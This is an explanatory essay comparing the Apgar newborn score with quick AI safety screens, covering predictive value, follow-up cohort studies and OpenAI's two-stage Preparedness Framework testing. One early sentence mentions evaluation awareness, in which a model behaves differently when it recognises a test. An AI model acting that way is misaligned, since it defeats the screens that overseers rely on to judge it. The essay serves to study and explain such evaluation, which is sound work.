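# Quick AI safety screens as forecasts of harm after release, compared with the Apgar score

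## The Apgar score, and the difference between screening, diagnosis and forecasting

A quick AI safety screen is a short, standard test that a developer, regulator or buyer gives to every artificial intelligence (AI) model of a certain kind to decide whether the model requires action or a closer look. Some screens are red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. A tester might send a new chatbot 400 requests for help with fraud, stalking or bomb-making, some disguised as fiction or homework, and count the replies that would be useful to a criminal. Others are capability screens, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, regardless of whether it usually would. A tester could take a copy of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse and ask it 200 multiple-choice questions about the laboratory skills needed to grow a dangerous virus.

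The results of a quick safety screen help someone decide now whether to release the model, hold it back, or test it further. People can also read them as predictions of how much harm the model will cause after release. The question is whether that reading is justified.

The Apgar score is an older example of a quick check that people are tempted to use as a forecast. Hospital staff rate nearly every newborn from 0 to 10 within minutes of birth. In large groups of children, low scores are associated with more deaths and disability. But the American professional bodies for paediatrics and obstetrics officially say the score should not be used to predict an individual child's outcome.

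### Three uses of a test

Screening is a quick check given to everyone to decide who needs something done. A midwife is screening when she looks over every newborn and calls a colleague to one who is limp and blue. Diagnosis means finding out whether a particular condition is present now, usually by a slower and fuller examination. For example, a doctor might measure the acidity of blood from the umbilical cord to help establish whether the baby ran short of oxygen during labour. A forecast, which in medicine is called a prognosis, states how likely a later outcome is over a given period, such as a one in ten chance that the baby will die within a month.

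A test can be useful for screening without providing a diagnosis or a forecast. Balest (2025), in the Merck Manual chapter *Neonatal Resuscitation*, points out that a low Apgar score is a finding and not a diagnosis, because it can come from a severe chronic problem with a poor outlook or from an acute one that staff can correct quickly. The midwife is right to act in both cases, but the same forecast for both babies would be wrong for at least one of them.

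We can measure how well a screen forecasts by counting cases. In an invented example, 1,000 cases take the same test, and each later either has a bad outcome or does not.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the case | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Test passes the case | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the outcome, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the test flags, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that the test passes, which is 882 of 980, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that go on to have the outcome. Even with this sensitivity and specificity, it is only 16 of 114, or 14%, so about six in seven flags are false alarms.

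There is no trick in the arithmetic. A 10% error rate in a very large healthy group produces 98 false alarms, and these swamp the 16 hits from a very small sick one. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Among 1,000 cases with a base rate of 20%, the same test flags 160 of the 200 that will have the outcome and 80 of the 800 that will not. The positive predictive value rises to 67%, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Interpreting a flag therefore also requires knowing how common the outcome is among the cases being tested.

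A flag in the 2% population may still be well worth acting on. It raises the estimated risk sevenfold, and if the response takes little effort, such as having a nurse look again, it hardly matters that most flags are false alarms. But a flag is a poor forecast for a particular case, because the outcome will still probably not happen.

Predictive validity is the degree to which researchers have shown that a test score predicts a later outcome. To show this, they need to fill in a table of this kind with real cases, followed for long enough to see their outcomes. For AI models, the rows would hold test results, including the clean result, a test run in which nobody saw a harmful output. The columns would hold deployment outcomes, meaning what happens once a model is in real use, from bad outputs to harm to people. One countable outcome is the misbehaviour rate, which is how often a model produces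 a defined kind of bad output per response or conversation in real use. Unlike a newborn, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently because of it.

### Five signs, ten points

Virginia Apgar, an anaesthetist at Columbia University in New York, developed the score between 1949 and 1952. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Obstetric Anesthesia and a Scorecard for Newborns, 1949-1958*, a junior doctor asked how to assess a newborn quickly and in a standard way, and Apgar jotted down five signs on the nearest piece of paper. Anaesthetists already watched these signs during surgery.

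Before the Apgar score, delivery rooms mostly timed the first breath or the first cry. Apgar explained why this worked badly in *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant* (1953). Babies of heavily sedated mothers often breathed once and then stopped for many minutes, so it was hard to say when breathing had begun, and some babies with brain injuries died without ever crying properly. Scoring her five signs did not require deciding when breathing or crying had begun.

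| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | None | Under 100 a minute | 100 a minute or more |
| Breathing | None | Slow, weak or irregular | Strong, with crying |
| Muscle tone | Limp | Some bending of the limbs | Active movement |
| Response to stimulation | None | Grimace | Cry, sneeze or cough |
| Colour | Blue or pale all over | Pink body, blue hands and feet | Pink all over |

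Staff add up the points one minute after birth and again at five minutes. In StatPearls (2024), a reference work for clinicians, a five-minute total of 7 to 10 counts as reassuring, 4 to 6 as moderately abnormal and 0 to 3 as low, and a baby who scores below 7 is scored again every five minutes until 20 minutes after birth. In *The Newborn (Apgar) Scoring System*, a retrospective from the mid-1960s, Apgar thought that observing the five signs should take no more than five seconds. She had chosen the 60-second mark after watching several hundred babies, because that was when their condition was worst.

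The five signs count equally in the total, but Apgar found heart rate the most useful and colour by far the least satisfactory. Many healthy babies keep blue hands and feet for several minutes, and skin pigment makes colour harder to judge. The table in the MSD Manuals' *Apgar Score* still includes a warning that colour may be less useful for prognosis in babies who are not white.

### What Apgar wanted the score for

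The common account that the Apgar score decides immediate action and predicts nothing oversimplifies its history on both points, though each appears in reputable sources. StatPearls says the score was designed to assess whether a baby needs help to start breathing, and *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality* calls the prediction of neurological outcomes "a use for which it was never intended".

In 1953, Apgar wanted a simple grading of newborns as a "basis for discussion and comparison of the results of obstetric practices", of pain relief for mothers and of resuscitation. She did not give treatment or prediction as its purpose. Most of the paper consists of such comparisons. Among babies born by caesarean section, the 83 whose mothers had spinal anaesthesia averaged 8.0, and the 54 whose mothers had general anaesthesia averaged 5.0. Reports that muscle relaxants did not cross the placenta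 had raised the possibility of combining one with a very light general anaesthetic. The 13 babies delivered this way averaged 5.0, the same as 41 delivered without the relaxant, and Apgar concluded that there was nothing to gain from it.

To compare groups of babies, the score only has to be a fair summary of each group's average condition one minute after birth. It does not have to predict anything about an individual child.

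But Apgar also checked the scores against deaths. Nine of the 65 babies who scored 0 to 2 died (14%), as did two of the 182 who scored 3 to 7 (1.1%) and one of the 772 who scored 8 to 10 (0.13%). She concluded that the prognosis was "excellent" for a baby with one of the top three scores and "poor" for a baby with one of the bottom three, so she was already using the score as a forecast in the paper that introduced it.

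Her figures can be worked through in the same way as the invented table, with a score of 0 to 2 as the flag. Twelve of 1,019 babies died, a base rate of 1.2%. Nine of the twelve were flagged, for a sensitivity of 75%, and 951 of the 1,007 who lived were not flagged, for a specificity of 94%. Of the 65 flagged babies, whose prognosis was "poor", 56 lived, so the positive predictive value was 14%. Even so, a baby in this group was about a hundred times as likely to die as a baby in the highest-scoring group.

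Apgar thought her groups were too small for much statistical analysis. One more death among the 772 high scorers would have doubled their death rate, and 13 of the 25 newborns who died at the hospital during those seven and a half months had no score. People who act on a warning also change the outcome it might have predicted, and more data would not fix this. Here, the staff treated the low scorers. Babies who got oxygen by pressure mask averaged 3.9 points, and those who got it through a tube in the windpipe averaged 2.1. The 14% is therefore the death rate among low-scoring babies after treatment, and without treatment it would presumably have been higher.

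In 1958 Apgar and four colleagues published a second report, this time on 15,348 babies. According to Arizona State University's *Evaluation of the Newborn Infant*, a summary of that report, 6% scored 0 to 2, 24% scored 3 to 7 and 70% scored 8 to 10. Deaths were again far more frequent among babies with low scores, here 4 or lower, and the group proposed treating such a score as a sign that a baby needs help to breathe. The common account dates this rule to the score's creation. The National Library of Medicine lists deciding on resuscitation among the score's early purposes, but the 1953 paper gives no cut-off for it. According to *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*, hospital staff in the past used the one-minute score to guide treatment.

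The second report also linked low scores to acidic blood, which was some evidence that the outward signs reflected the baby's internal state. Low scores also went with low blood oxygen according to the Arizona State University summary, but the National Library of Medicine history contradicts this. Apgar agreed with the history, writing that the one-minute score reflects the acid-base state of the blood and not its oxygen.

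In the same retrospective, Apgar put forecasting first among her aims. She wrote that the original intention had been "to predict survival", to compare methods of resuscitation, and to compare the experience of different hospitals. Her recollection may be slightly inaccurate, since the 1953 paper's statement of purpose does not mention survival, but the paper does report deaths and discuss prognosis. By Apgar's own account, others later showed the score's value for predicting neurological problems, so the phrase "never intended" is fair for neurology but not for survival.

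By the mid-1960s it was also clear that the five-minute score predicted survival better than the one-minute score. Apgar accepted this but insisted on keeping the one-minute score. She argued that if staff first assessed babies at five minutes, a fair number would go untreated in the meantime, and more of them would die or come to harm. The five-minute score therefore came too late to replace the one-minute score as a screen, even though it was the better forecast.

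### Why the score no longer decides treatment

In 2015, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists issued a joint statement, *The Apgar Score*, to replace a 2006 version. In a passage quoted in Contemporary Pediatrics' *AAP recommends Apgar score expansion*, they explain that resuscitation has to start before the one-minute score exists, so the score cannot determine whether a baby needs resuscitation at the outset, which steps to take, or when to take them.

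Apgar had already heard of clinics that waited for the one-minute score before beginning active resuscitation. She called this wrong, and pointed out that the pH of a baby's blood can drop from 7.4 to 6.9, a large increase in acidity, in less than five minutes.

Staff now go by simpler criteria. The first step in the American Heart Association's (2025) flowchart is to check whether the baby is full term, has good muscle tone, and is breathing or crying. The association's *Part 5* (2025), the newborn chapter of its resuscitation guidelines, recommends assisted ventilation for a baby who is not breathing within 60 seconds of birth, or whose heart rate stays below 100 despite drying and stimulation. Staff still check tone, breathing and heart rate, which are three of Apgar's five signs, but they no longer add up a score or wait before acting.

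The one-minute score still gives some information about the minutes that follow. *Assessing the postnatal condition* (Mense, Nögel and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 2,093 newborns, 92% of them very premature, from two earlier studies. Staff in those studies had used a modified Apgar score that describes the baby's condition regardless of the treatment under way. A score of 4 or less at one minute identified the babies who received a breathing tube, chest compressions or adrenaline at five to ten minutes with a sensitivity of 51%, a specificity of 86% and a positive predictive value of 61%. Raising the cut-off to 7 increased the sensitivity to 84% but lowered the specificity to 52% and the positive predictive value to 45%. The better cut-off depends on what staff do when a baby is flagged. If they call an experienced colleague into the room, as Mense and colleagues suggest, many false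 alarms are tolerable.

In an ordinary maternity ward, the 61% positive predictive value of a score of 4 or less would drop to between 3% and 4%, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, which is doubtful among mostly healthy full-term babies. The study's figures fit a base rate of about 30%, because the original researchers had chosen babies at high risk. Among newborns in general, the American Heart Association estimates that about 1% need advanced resuscitation.

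*The Apgar Score* states that the score "does not predict individual neonatal mortality or neurologic outcome" and that nobody should use it for that purpose. Balest took the same position in 2025 on both treatment and prognosis. Taken literally, "does not predict" is too strong, given the hundredfold difference in deaths between the highest- and lowest-scoring babies in Apgar's first series. The defensible reading is that the score does not predict well enough to tell parents what will happen to their child. Kristi Watterberg, who co-wrote the statement, was more careful when she told Contemporary Pediatrics that a low five-minute score is associated in population studies with more deaths and more cerebral palsy (a lasting disorder of movement), but that most babies with low scores will not have cerebral palsy.

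The 2015 statement made one partial exception. According to Contemporary Pediatrics, it allowed that a score of 0 persisting beyond ten minutes may help staff decide whether to continue resuscitation, because few such babies survive with normal neurological outcomes. A score of 0 means, among other things, that the baby has no heartbeat, so this is the case where the score seems most likely to work as an individual forecast. But by the time of the 2024 StatPearls entry, newer evidence showed that a significant portion of these babies survive, many without disability, and experts no longer recommended stopping at ten minutes. The American Heart Association now advises that a team may discuss a change of course with the family at 20 minutes without a heart rate.

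### What the score is for now

The two American bodies still regard the score as a convenient, accepted way to describe a newborn's condition right after birth and the baby's response to resuscitation. They also want staff to record any treatment the baby was receiving at the time, on an expanded form with boxes for oxygen, assisted ventilation, chest compressions and adrenaline. A score of 6 means something different in a baby breathing unaided than in one on a ventilator. Some researchers still use the score for prediction. *The contribution of low Apgar scores in identifying neonates with short-term morbidities* cites a review of 501 papers from 2018 and 2019, of which 19% used the score as a prognostic factor.

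Description also serves the purpose Apgar announced in 1953, comparing practices and hospitals, but only if people score honestly and consistently. Problems with this appeared early. Apgar wrote in the first paper that it was "most gratifying" to see how keenly the hospital's junior obstetricians competed over the scores, and how proud they were of a high one. By the mid-1960s she was less pleased, and wrote that the person who delivers a baby is invariably caught up in the outcome and cannot judge the total accurately. Some scorers claimed never to have had a baby below 5. In Finland, where the midwife who delivered the baby also gave the score, 83% of babies in one set of figures got a perfect 10. Even in a large American study that mostly used specially trained observers, the share of 10s ranged from 0.6% in one hospital to 31.1% in another.

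Some of that spread may have been real, since hospitals differed in their obstetrics and anaesthetics. The National Library of Medicine says Apgar discovered that obstetricians almost always rated their own babies several points higher than their colleagues did. Apgar herself was more cautious, saying she knew of no reliable study that compared scorers and had only a strong impression. She recommended that someone other than the person delivering the baby give the score, and that every delivery room have an automatic timer fixed to the wall and set for 60 seconds. She thought 55 seconds would have been better, to leave time for observing the baby, but one-minute timers were cheaper.

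## What follow-up studies of newborns show about the score as a predictor

Large studies of babies born near term nearly always find a link between the Apgar score and a child's later health, even though uneven scoring should obscure it. Most of this evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers take a large group of newborns with recorded scores and, years later, count how many children at each score have died or developed a disability.

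### Cerebral palsy in four cohorts

Nelson and Ellenberg ran the first large follow-up study, *Apgar scores as predictors of chronic neurologic disability* (1981), which followed about 49,000 children born in twelve American teaching hospitals to the age of seven. Ehrenstein's later review, *Association of Apgar scores with death and neurologic disability* (2009), reports that among the babies of normal birth weight in that study, 4.7% of those who scored 0 to 3 at five minutes developed cerebral palsy, compared with 0.2% of those who scored 7 to 10.

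In the same data, looking only for low scores would have missed most cases of cerebral palsy, because 73% of the affected children had scored 7 to 10 at five minutes. Only 399 normal-weight babies were in the lowest group, so a 4.7% risk meant about 19 cases. There were 43,047 high scorers, so even a 0.2% risk meant 65 to 108 cases, depending on the rounding.

Even among children who still scored 0 to 3 at ten minutes or later and survived, 80% had no major handicap at early school age. In normal-weight babies, the risk of cerebral palsy was 0.7% if a score below 4 lasted no more than a minute, but 57.1% if it lasted 20 minutes. The higher figure would be a usable forecast for an individual child, but very few babies score that low for 20 minutes and survive, so it is presumably based on a handful of children.

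The later cohorts come from the Nordic countries, where personal identity numbers let researchers link birth and hospital records for the whole population. *Association of cerebral palsy with Apgar score* (Lie, Grøholt and Eskild, 2010) covered 543,064 Norwegian children who had survived their first year. Cerebral palsy developed in 11% of those who scored under 3 at five minutes and in 0.1% of those who scored 10. Again, most of the children with cerebral palsy had looked fine at birth, with 80% scoring above 6. In an accompanying editorial, *Apgar score and risk of cerebral palsy*, Paneth (2010) pointed out that the study confirmed the main American findings in a sample ten times larger.

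Persson and colleagues (2018) studied more than 1.2 million Swedish children born at term without malformations, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Apgar scores in neonates predict risk of cerebral palsy and epilepsy* (2018). Cerebral palsy developed in 1,221 of them, or 0.1%, and each point lost at five minutes was associated with a higher risk. Compared with a score of 10, the hazard ratio, which compares how fast cases arise in two groups, was 1.9 for a score of 9 and 277.7 for a score of 0, according to a digest from the medical publisher NEJM. The 277.7 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 154.4 to 499.5 reported in the Italian paediatric journal Quaderni acp (2018), but even the lower bound is very high.

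The ratio of 277.7 for babies who scored 0 applies to a very small baseline risk. Among the Swedish babies who scored 10, 0.065% developed cerebral palsy, or about one in 1,500. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 18% for a baby who scored 0. This is rough, because the ratio adjusts for other differences between the groups, but it suggests that around four in five of these babies would not have cerebral palsy. For a baby who scored 9, the risk is about one in 800.

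In the newest cohort study, *Cerebral Palsy Risk by Combined Apgar Score and Umbilical Cord Blood pH*, Pedersen, Lindhard and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a second measurement improves prediction. They studied 825,159 Danish children born at 35 weeks or later, of whom 799 had cerebral palsy. They combined the five-minute score with the acidity of umbilical cord blood, where a pH under 7.00 is a sign of serious oxygen shortage.

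| Five-minute score | Cord blood pH | Children | Cerebral palsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Under 7.00 | 145 | 22 (15.2%) |
| 0 to 3 | 7.20 or more | 388 | 8 (2.1%) |
| 7 to 10 | Under 7.00 | 2,463 | 14 (0.6%) |

Among the lowest scorers, the blood test usefully separates children with a 15% risk of cerebral palsy from those with a 2% risk. But 85% of the children with the worst result on both measures did not have cerebral palsy, and the 22 who did made up less than 4% of all cases. Of the 631 children with cerebral palsy whom Pedersen and colleagues could sort by score, pH and severity, 549 (87%) had scored 7 to 10.

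The score predicts the most severe cases better. Only 13% of those 631 children had scored below 7, compared with 37% (35 of 94) of those with severe cerebral palsy. In Norway, too, Lie and colleagues found that the score was by far most strongly linked to quadriplegia, which affects all four limbs. A parent might reasonably care more about these cases than about the total, although most of these children still had normal scores.

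### Epilepsy in one Danish county

In *Apgar score and hospitalization for epilepsy in childhood*, Ehrenstein, Sørensen and colleagues (2006) followed 131,853 children born in North Jutland between 1978 and 2001 for up to 12 years each, and published enough counts for a full worked example. The outcome was a first hospital stay with a diagnosis of epilepsy. Here, a five-minute score below 7 counts as the flag.

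| | Hospitalised with epilepsy | Not hospitalised with epilepsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 to 6 (flagged) | 27 | 1,296 | 1,323 |
| Score 7 to 10 (passed) | 788 | 129,742 | 130,530 |
| Total | 815 | 131,038 | 131,853 |

Low scores flagged 27 of the 815 children who developed epilepsy, a sensitivity of 3.3%. The positive predictive value is 2.0%, since 1,323 children were flagged in all. Among the 130,530 children who passed, 788, or 0.6%, developed epilepsy. The specificity is 99%, but a test that flagged 1% of children at random would have the same specificity. Picking 1,323 children at random would have caught about 8 of the cases, so low scores clearly carry some information, but far too little to find most of the children who will have epilepsy.

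These raw counts don't account for how long each child was followed. The median follow-up was 8.4 years for children who scored 0 to 3, 9.8 years for those who scored 4 to 6, and 12 years for the rest. Many of the low scorers had died. In nearly the same set of births, 30% of babies with a score below 4 died within a year, compared with 14% of those who scored 4 to 6 and 0.4% of those who scored 7 or more. The raw counts include a baby who died in the first week under "not hospitalised", although that baby had no chance of being hospitalised with epilepsy later in childhood.

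The researchers therefore also estimated the risk from birth to the twelfth birthday, allowing for how long they had observed each child. *Apgar score and hospitalization for epilepsy in childhood* reports 12-year risks of 3.5% for scores below 7 and 0.8% for the others. A score below 7 looks like a better predictor by this measure, but 96 or 97 of every 100 children with such a score who were followed for the full period would still have no hospital stay for epilepsy.

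The score's predictive strength also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Half of the epilepsy cases among low scorers came in the first year of life, and none of the children who scored 0 to 3 had a first hospital stay for epilepsy after turning six. After adjustment for birth weight, length of pregnancy, birth defects and other differences, a low score was associated with 4.9 times the risk in the first year and 2.4 times the risk over the whole period, compared with 4.3 times over the whole period without adjustment. Doctors know the baby's weight and how early it was born, so the adjusted 2.4 is closer to what the score adds for them. The unadjusted ratio would suit a doctor who knew only the score.

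The epilepsy diagnoses are also somewhat uncertain. Ehrenstein and colleagues checked 69 of the hospital diagnoses against paper records and could confirm epilepsy in only 52. The others included suspected seizures, coding errors and one case of asphyxia. Mistakes like the asphyxia case are plausibly more common among newborns with low scores, and if so, part of the association between low scores and epilepsy comes from errors in the records. None of the confirmed cases had a low score, but at a sensitivity of 3.3% only about two would be expected, so the check could not show whether such errors contributed to the association.

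### Large ratios and small risks

Epidemiologists take a fourfold risk seriously, and it is natural to assume that an effect of that size will give good predictions. Some simple arithmetic shows how much larger it would have to be. For the flagged child:

risk if flagged = risk ratio × risk if not flagged

In the Danish data, the risk of epilepsy after a low score is about 4.3 × 0.8%, or 3.5%. The ratio would have to be above 60 for epilepsy to be more likely than not. For cerebral palsy, with the Swedish baseline of 0.065%, the ratio would have to be nearly 770. Persson and colleagues found a ratio of 278 for a score of 0 at five minutes.

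The share of all cases that the flag picks up follows from a similar formula:

sensitivity = (share flagged × risk ratio) ÷ [(share flagged × risk ratio) + share not flagged]

The raw Danish counts give a ratio of 3.4. At that ratio, flagging 1% of children picks up 3.3% of all cases, as in the worked example. The ratio would have to be 99 for the flagged 1% to include half of all cases.

Flagging more children does not help much. Anema, Ravelli and colleagues linked the 5-minute Apgar scores of 1.6 million Dutch children to school records and counted those who spent at least a year in special education (*The 5-min Apgar score and primary school performance*, 2025).

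| Five-minute score | Children | In special education | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1,493 | 214 | 14.3% |
| 4 to 6 | 11,671 | 1,257 | 10.8% |
| 7 | 18,591 | 1,693 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 59,410 | 4,836 | 8.1% |
| 9 | 290,501 | 20,842 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 1,236,421 | 74,131 | 6.0% |

The share of children in special education fell steadily as the score rose, even after adjustment for the mother's age, education and neighbourhood. But 72% of the children in special education had a perfect score. Flagging everyone below 10 would catch the other 28%, but it would also flag 24% of all Dutch children, which is scarcely better than choosing children at random. Among the lowest scorers, 40.7% got a recommendation for one of the two higher tracks of secondary school, compared with 45.0% of children who scored 10.

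The score predicts best when the outcome is close to what it measures. Ehrenstein cites an American study of 150,000 infants. Among babies born at term, 244 in 1,000 of those who scored 0 to 3 at five minutes died within a month, compared with 0.2 in 1,000 of those who scored 7 to 10. The lowest scorers were more than a thousand times as likely to die, although three quarters of them survived the month. Babies with low scores are tens or hundreds of times as likely as those with normal scores to have cerebral palsy, about four times as likely to have epilepsy, and about twice as likely to need special education. As adults, the two groups differ by an average of one or two IQ points.

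Ehrenstein explains that the score is only loosely connected to later disability because each step between them is uncertain. A low score may result from a shortage of oxygen that injures the brain, but also from an infection, a malformation or the mother's anaesthetic. In one study she reviews, 70% of term babies who scored 0 to 3 had signs of this kind of brain injury, as did 14% of those who scored 4 to 6 and none of those who scored higher. The injury does not always lead to lasting disability, and it accounts for only about a fifth of cerebral palsy. A high score can therefore be good evidence that the birth went well without being much help in predicting whether the child will have the condition.

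"3.5% by age 12" is a good forecast, and a doctor could honestly give it to parents. A health service with money for extra check-ups for 1% of children would also do better to choose low scorers than to choose at random. The official rule against predicting an individual's outcome is best understood as a guard against going from "four times the usual risk" to "this child will be disabled". But even the 3.5% forecast is only right if the figure applies to the child in front of the doctor, who may have been born earlier or later than the children studied, or somewhere else.

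### Other babies, other countries

The score's weakness as a predictor is clearest in babies born very early. In *Apgar Score and Neurodevelopmental Outcomes at Age 5 Years*, Ehrhardt, Aubert and colleagues (2023) followed 996 European children born before 28 weeks and concluded that low scores were not associated with their thinking or movement skills at age five. Such babies tend to be limp and breathe weakly because they are immature, even when nothing has injured them, so a low score is weaker evidence of harm.

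The conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. Before adjustment, children who had scored 0 to 3 had IQs 10.4 points lower on average than those who had scored 9 or 10, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Adjusting for how early they were born, their size and their sex cut the gap to 5.1 points, which could be due to chance. So the score did provide some information about IQ, but mostly information that the doctors already had. However, the lowest group had only 49 children, and the adjusted interval included a gap as large as 13.7 points. For movement skills, the main analysis found no clear difference even before adjustment.

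Deaths also make it harder to tell how well the score predicts disability. Of the 2,522 babies born alive in this cohort, 851 died in hospital, and the researchers followed up only 62% of the children who reached age five. In the Norwegian data, 81% of the babies who weighed under 1,500 grams and scored below 4 died in their first year. If a low score is a good predictor of death, many of the children for whom it might have predicted disability die before they can be assessed.

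An association can also weaken because risk is higher among babies with good scores. Lie and colleagues found that at normal birth weight, the odds of cerebral palsy were 125 times higher for scores below 4 than for scores above 8, but below 1,500 grams they were only 5 times higher. Among babies who scored below 4, the risk was between 10% and 17% in every weight group. The smallest babies were at considerable risk even with good scores, so a high score was far less reassuring for them.

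Hospital staff in different countries use the scale differently, which makes it hard to apply one country's risk figures in another. *Association between Apgar scores of 7 to 9 and neonatal mortality* (Razaz, Cnattingius and Joseph, 2019) cites an international comparison in which the share of babies who got a 10 at five minutes ranged from 8.8% to 92.7%. Differences in health could not plausibly explain that range. In the paper's own study of 1.55 million Swedish term babies with scores of 7 or more, 89% got a 10. Breathing trouble affected 4.2% of those who got a 9 at five minutes and 0.8% of those who got a 10, so in Sweden a 9 is a mild warning. Where fewer than one baby in ten gets a 10, a 9 is probably an ordinary score for a healthy baby, and quoting the Swedish risk to parents would worry them needlessly.

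Ehrhardt, Behboodi and colleagues (2025), in *Five‐Minute Apgar Scores and Its Prognostic Value for Mortality and Severe Morbidity*, studied 7,900 babies born before 32 weeks in 11 European countries. The share with a five-minute score below 7 ranged from 14% in Denmark to 40% in Poland, and differences among the babies did not explain the pattern. Low scores were associated with a higher risk of death everywhere. They were associated with severe bleeding in the brain only in countries where low scores were less common, which would be expected if staff there gave them only to babies in serious trouble. The study reports the same pattern for chronic lung disease and long hospital stays, but the statistical support is weaker for lung disease and almost absent for long stays.

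Forecasts based on the score also go out of date. Scores below 4 were about ten times as common in Nelson and Ellenberg's American cohort, born around 1960, as in the Norwegian one a generation later. Anema and colleagues report that the share of babies in the Netherlands scoring below 7 rose from 1.04% to 1.42% between 2010 and 2019. The old risk estimates might still apply to each low-scoring baby if newborns' health had got worse, but they would be too high if midwives had started scoring more strictly.

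Treatment can also change the relationship between score and outcome. In 2007 and 2008 Danish hospitals began cooling newborns who showed signs of brain injury from lack of oxygen, a treatment that protects the brain. Pedersen and colleagues compared children who had both a score below 7 and a cord blood pH under 7.20 with children who were normal on both. The first group's risk of cerebral palsy was 67 times as high as the second's among births up to 2008 and 35 times as high from 2009 on. The confidence intervals overlap slightly and other care improved in the same years, so cooling may not explain the whole drop. Still, a doctor who used the older ratio in 2015 would probably have overestimated such a newborn's risk.

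### Stopping at ten minutes

A forecast of a poor outcome can look wrong in hindsight because treatment worked, or right because doctors withheld it. For example, doctors long took an Apgar score of 0 at ten minutes as a reason to stop resuscitation, and stopping could itself make the forecast of death come true.

In her 2009 review, Ehrenstein cites a pooled analysis of eight studies covering 94 babies whose score had stayed at 0 for ten minutes. Of these, 78 died within hours or days, and most of the survivors had severe disabilities. This seemed to be strong evidence for stopping resuscitation, and a team that knew these figures might well stop at ten minutes to spare the baby and the family. But a baby with no heartbeat dies when the team stops, and the death is then recorded as another bad outcome after a score of 0.

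Suppose 100 babies score 0 at ten minutes, and 40 of them would live if staff kept treating them. Staff believe the outlook is hopeless and stop treating 80, who all die. They continue with the other 20, and 8 survive. The recorded death rate is then 92%, although it would have been 60% if staff had continued treating all 100. The next team to look up the figure will have even more reason to stop, and collecting more records of the same kind would only make the 92% look more certain.

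Real records show signs of the same problem. In the 2025 study by Ehrhardt and colleagues, 534 of the very premature babies with scores below 7 died, 248 of them in the labour ward. The researchers did not know whether staff had intended to resuscitate. After adjustment, babies with low scores were 2.24 times as likely to die as other babies when all deaths were counted, and 1.74 times as likely when only deaths after admission to intensive care were counted, by which point staff had at least begun treatment. Some of the difference is surely because the sickest babies die first. Some of it may be because staff did not try to save babies they expected to die. It is somewhat reassuring that the results were similar without births before 24 weeks, where decisions not to treat are most likely.

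Ehrhardt and colleagues (2023), citing studies from 2022, report that at least half of the surviving children who had scored 0 at ten minutes had no disability or only a mild one. This contradicts the earlier finding that most survivors were severely disabled. The figure covers only survivors and does not show how many more children would have lived if every team had continued resuscitation.

In 2020, the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, whose evidence reviews inform national guidelines, dropped the score as a criterion for stopping resuscitation. The American Heart Association's 2025 guidance places the conversation with the family about stopping at about 20 minutes without a heart rate, up from ten. As hospitals follow this guidance, they will learn what happens to babies whose hearts restart between ten and 20 minutes, but much less about babies who might have recovered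 after that.

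## How quick AI safety screens are used and read

Doctors can look up how to read an Apgar score in an official statement, but readers of AI safety scores mostly have to work out the meaning from documents by the companies and organisations that produce the scores. People may use a score to trigger a next step, to describe how a model behaves now, or to forecast harm. One score can serve all three purposes, so it helps to look at what people decide when they see it.

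### Short tests and deep dives at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a two-stage system covering three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. The framework addresses very large harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI first runs "Scalable Evaluations" on every model covered by its framework. These are automated tests of abilities that stand in for the dangerous one. For example, OpenAI tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, and a score above it means the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability.

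The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has reached the level and recommend safeguards. It can ask for a "Deep Dive", which might involve expert red-teamers or a study in a biology laboratory. If the scores stayed below the thresholds, it can conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

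OpenAI's automated tests are a screen, and its deep dives are close to a diagnosis. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, calls the automated tests "cheap" and the deep dives "rigorous". OpenAI says it uses automated tests because it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up.

OpenAI wants these tests to have "high precision and high recall", which are other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity. The tests are supposed to detect whether a model has reached a certain level of ability, which a fuller test can check before release. Even a test that detected this perfectly would not measure how often models with that ability go on to contribute to a disaster.

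Nobody can fill that gap with follow-up studies like those researchers did on newborns. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, so there are hardly any past cases to count. OpenAI also requires that the tested abilities "closely track the potential for the severe harm", but it has to establish this by reasoning about how an attacker would use the model.

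A high score leads to more work, while a low score can end the inquiry. If the group recommends no further action on a model that millions of people will use, it is in effect predicting that the model will not contribute to the kind of catastrophe tested for.

To reduce the risk of error, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. This is sensible, but it makes a low score harder to interpret. To conclude from a lower bound that the model falls short of the dangerous level, readers must also assume how much better it could do with other tools or more skilful users. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account.

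A low score can also apply to later models. If a model stayed below the "High" level, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a smaller or adapted version, unless OpenAI has reason to think the new version is significantly more capable.

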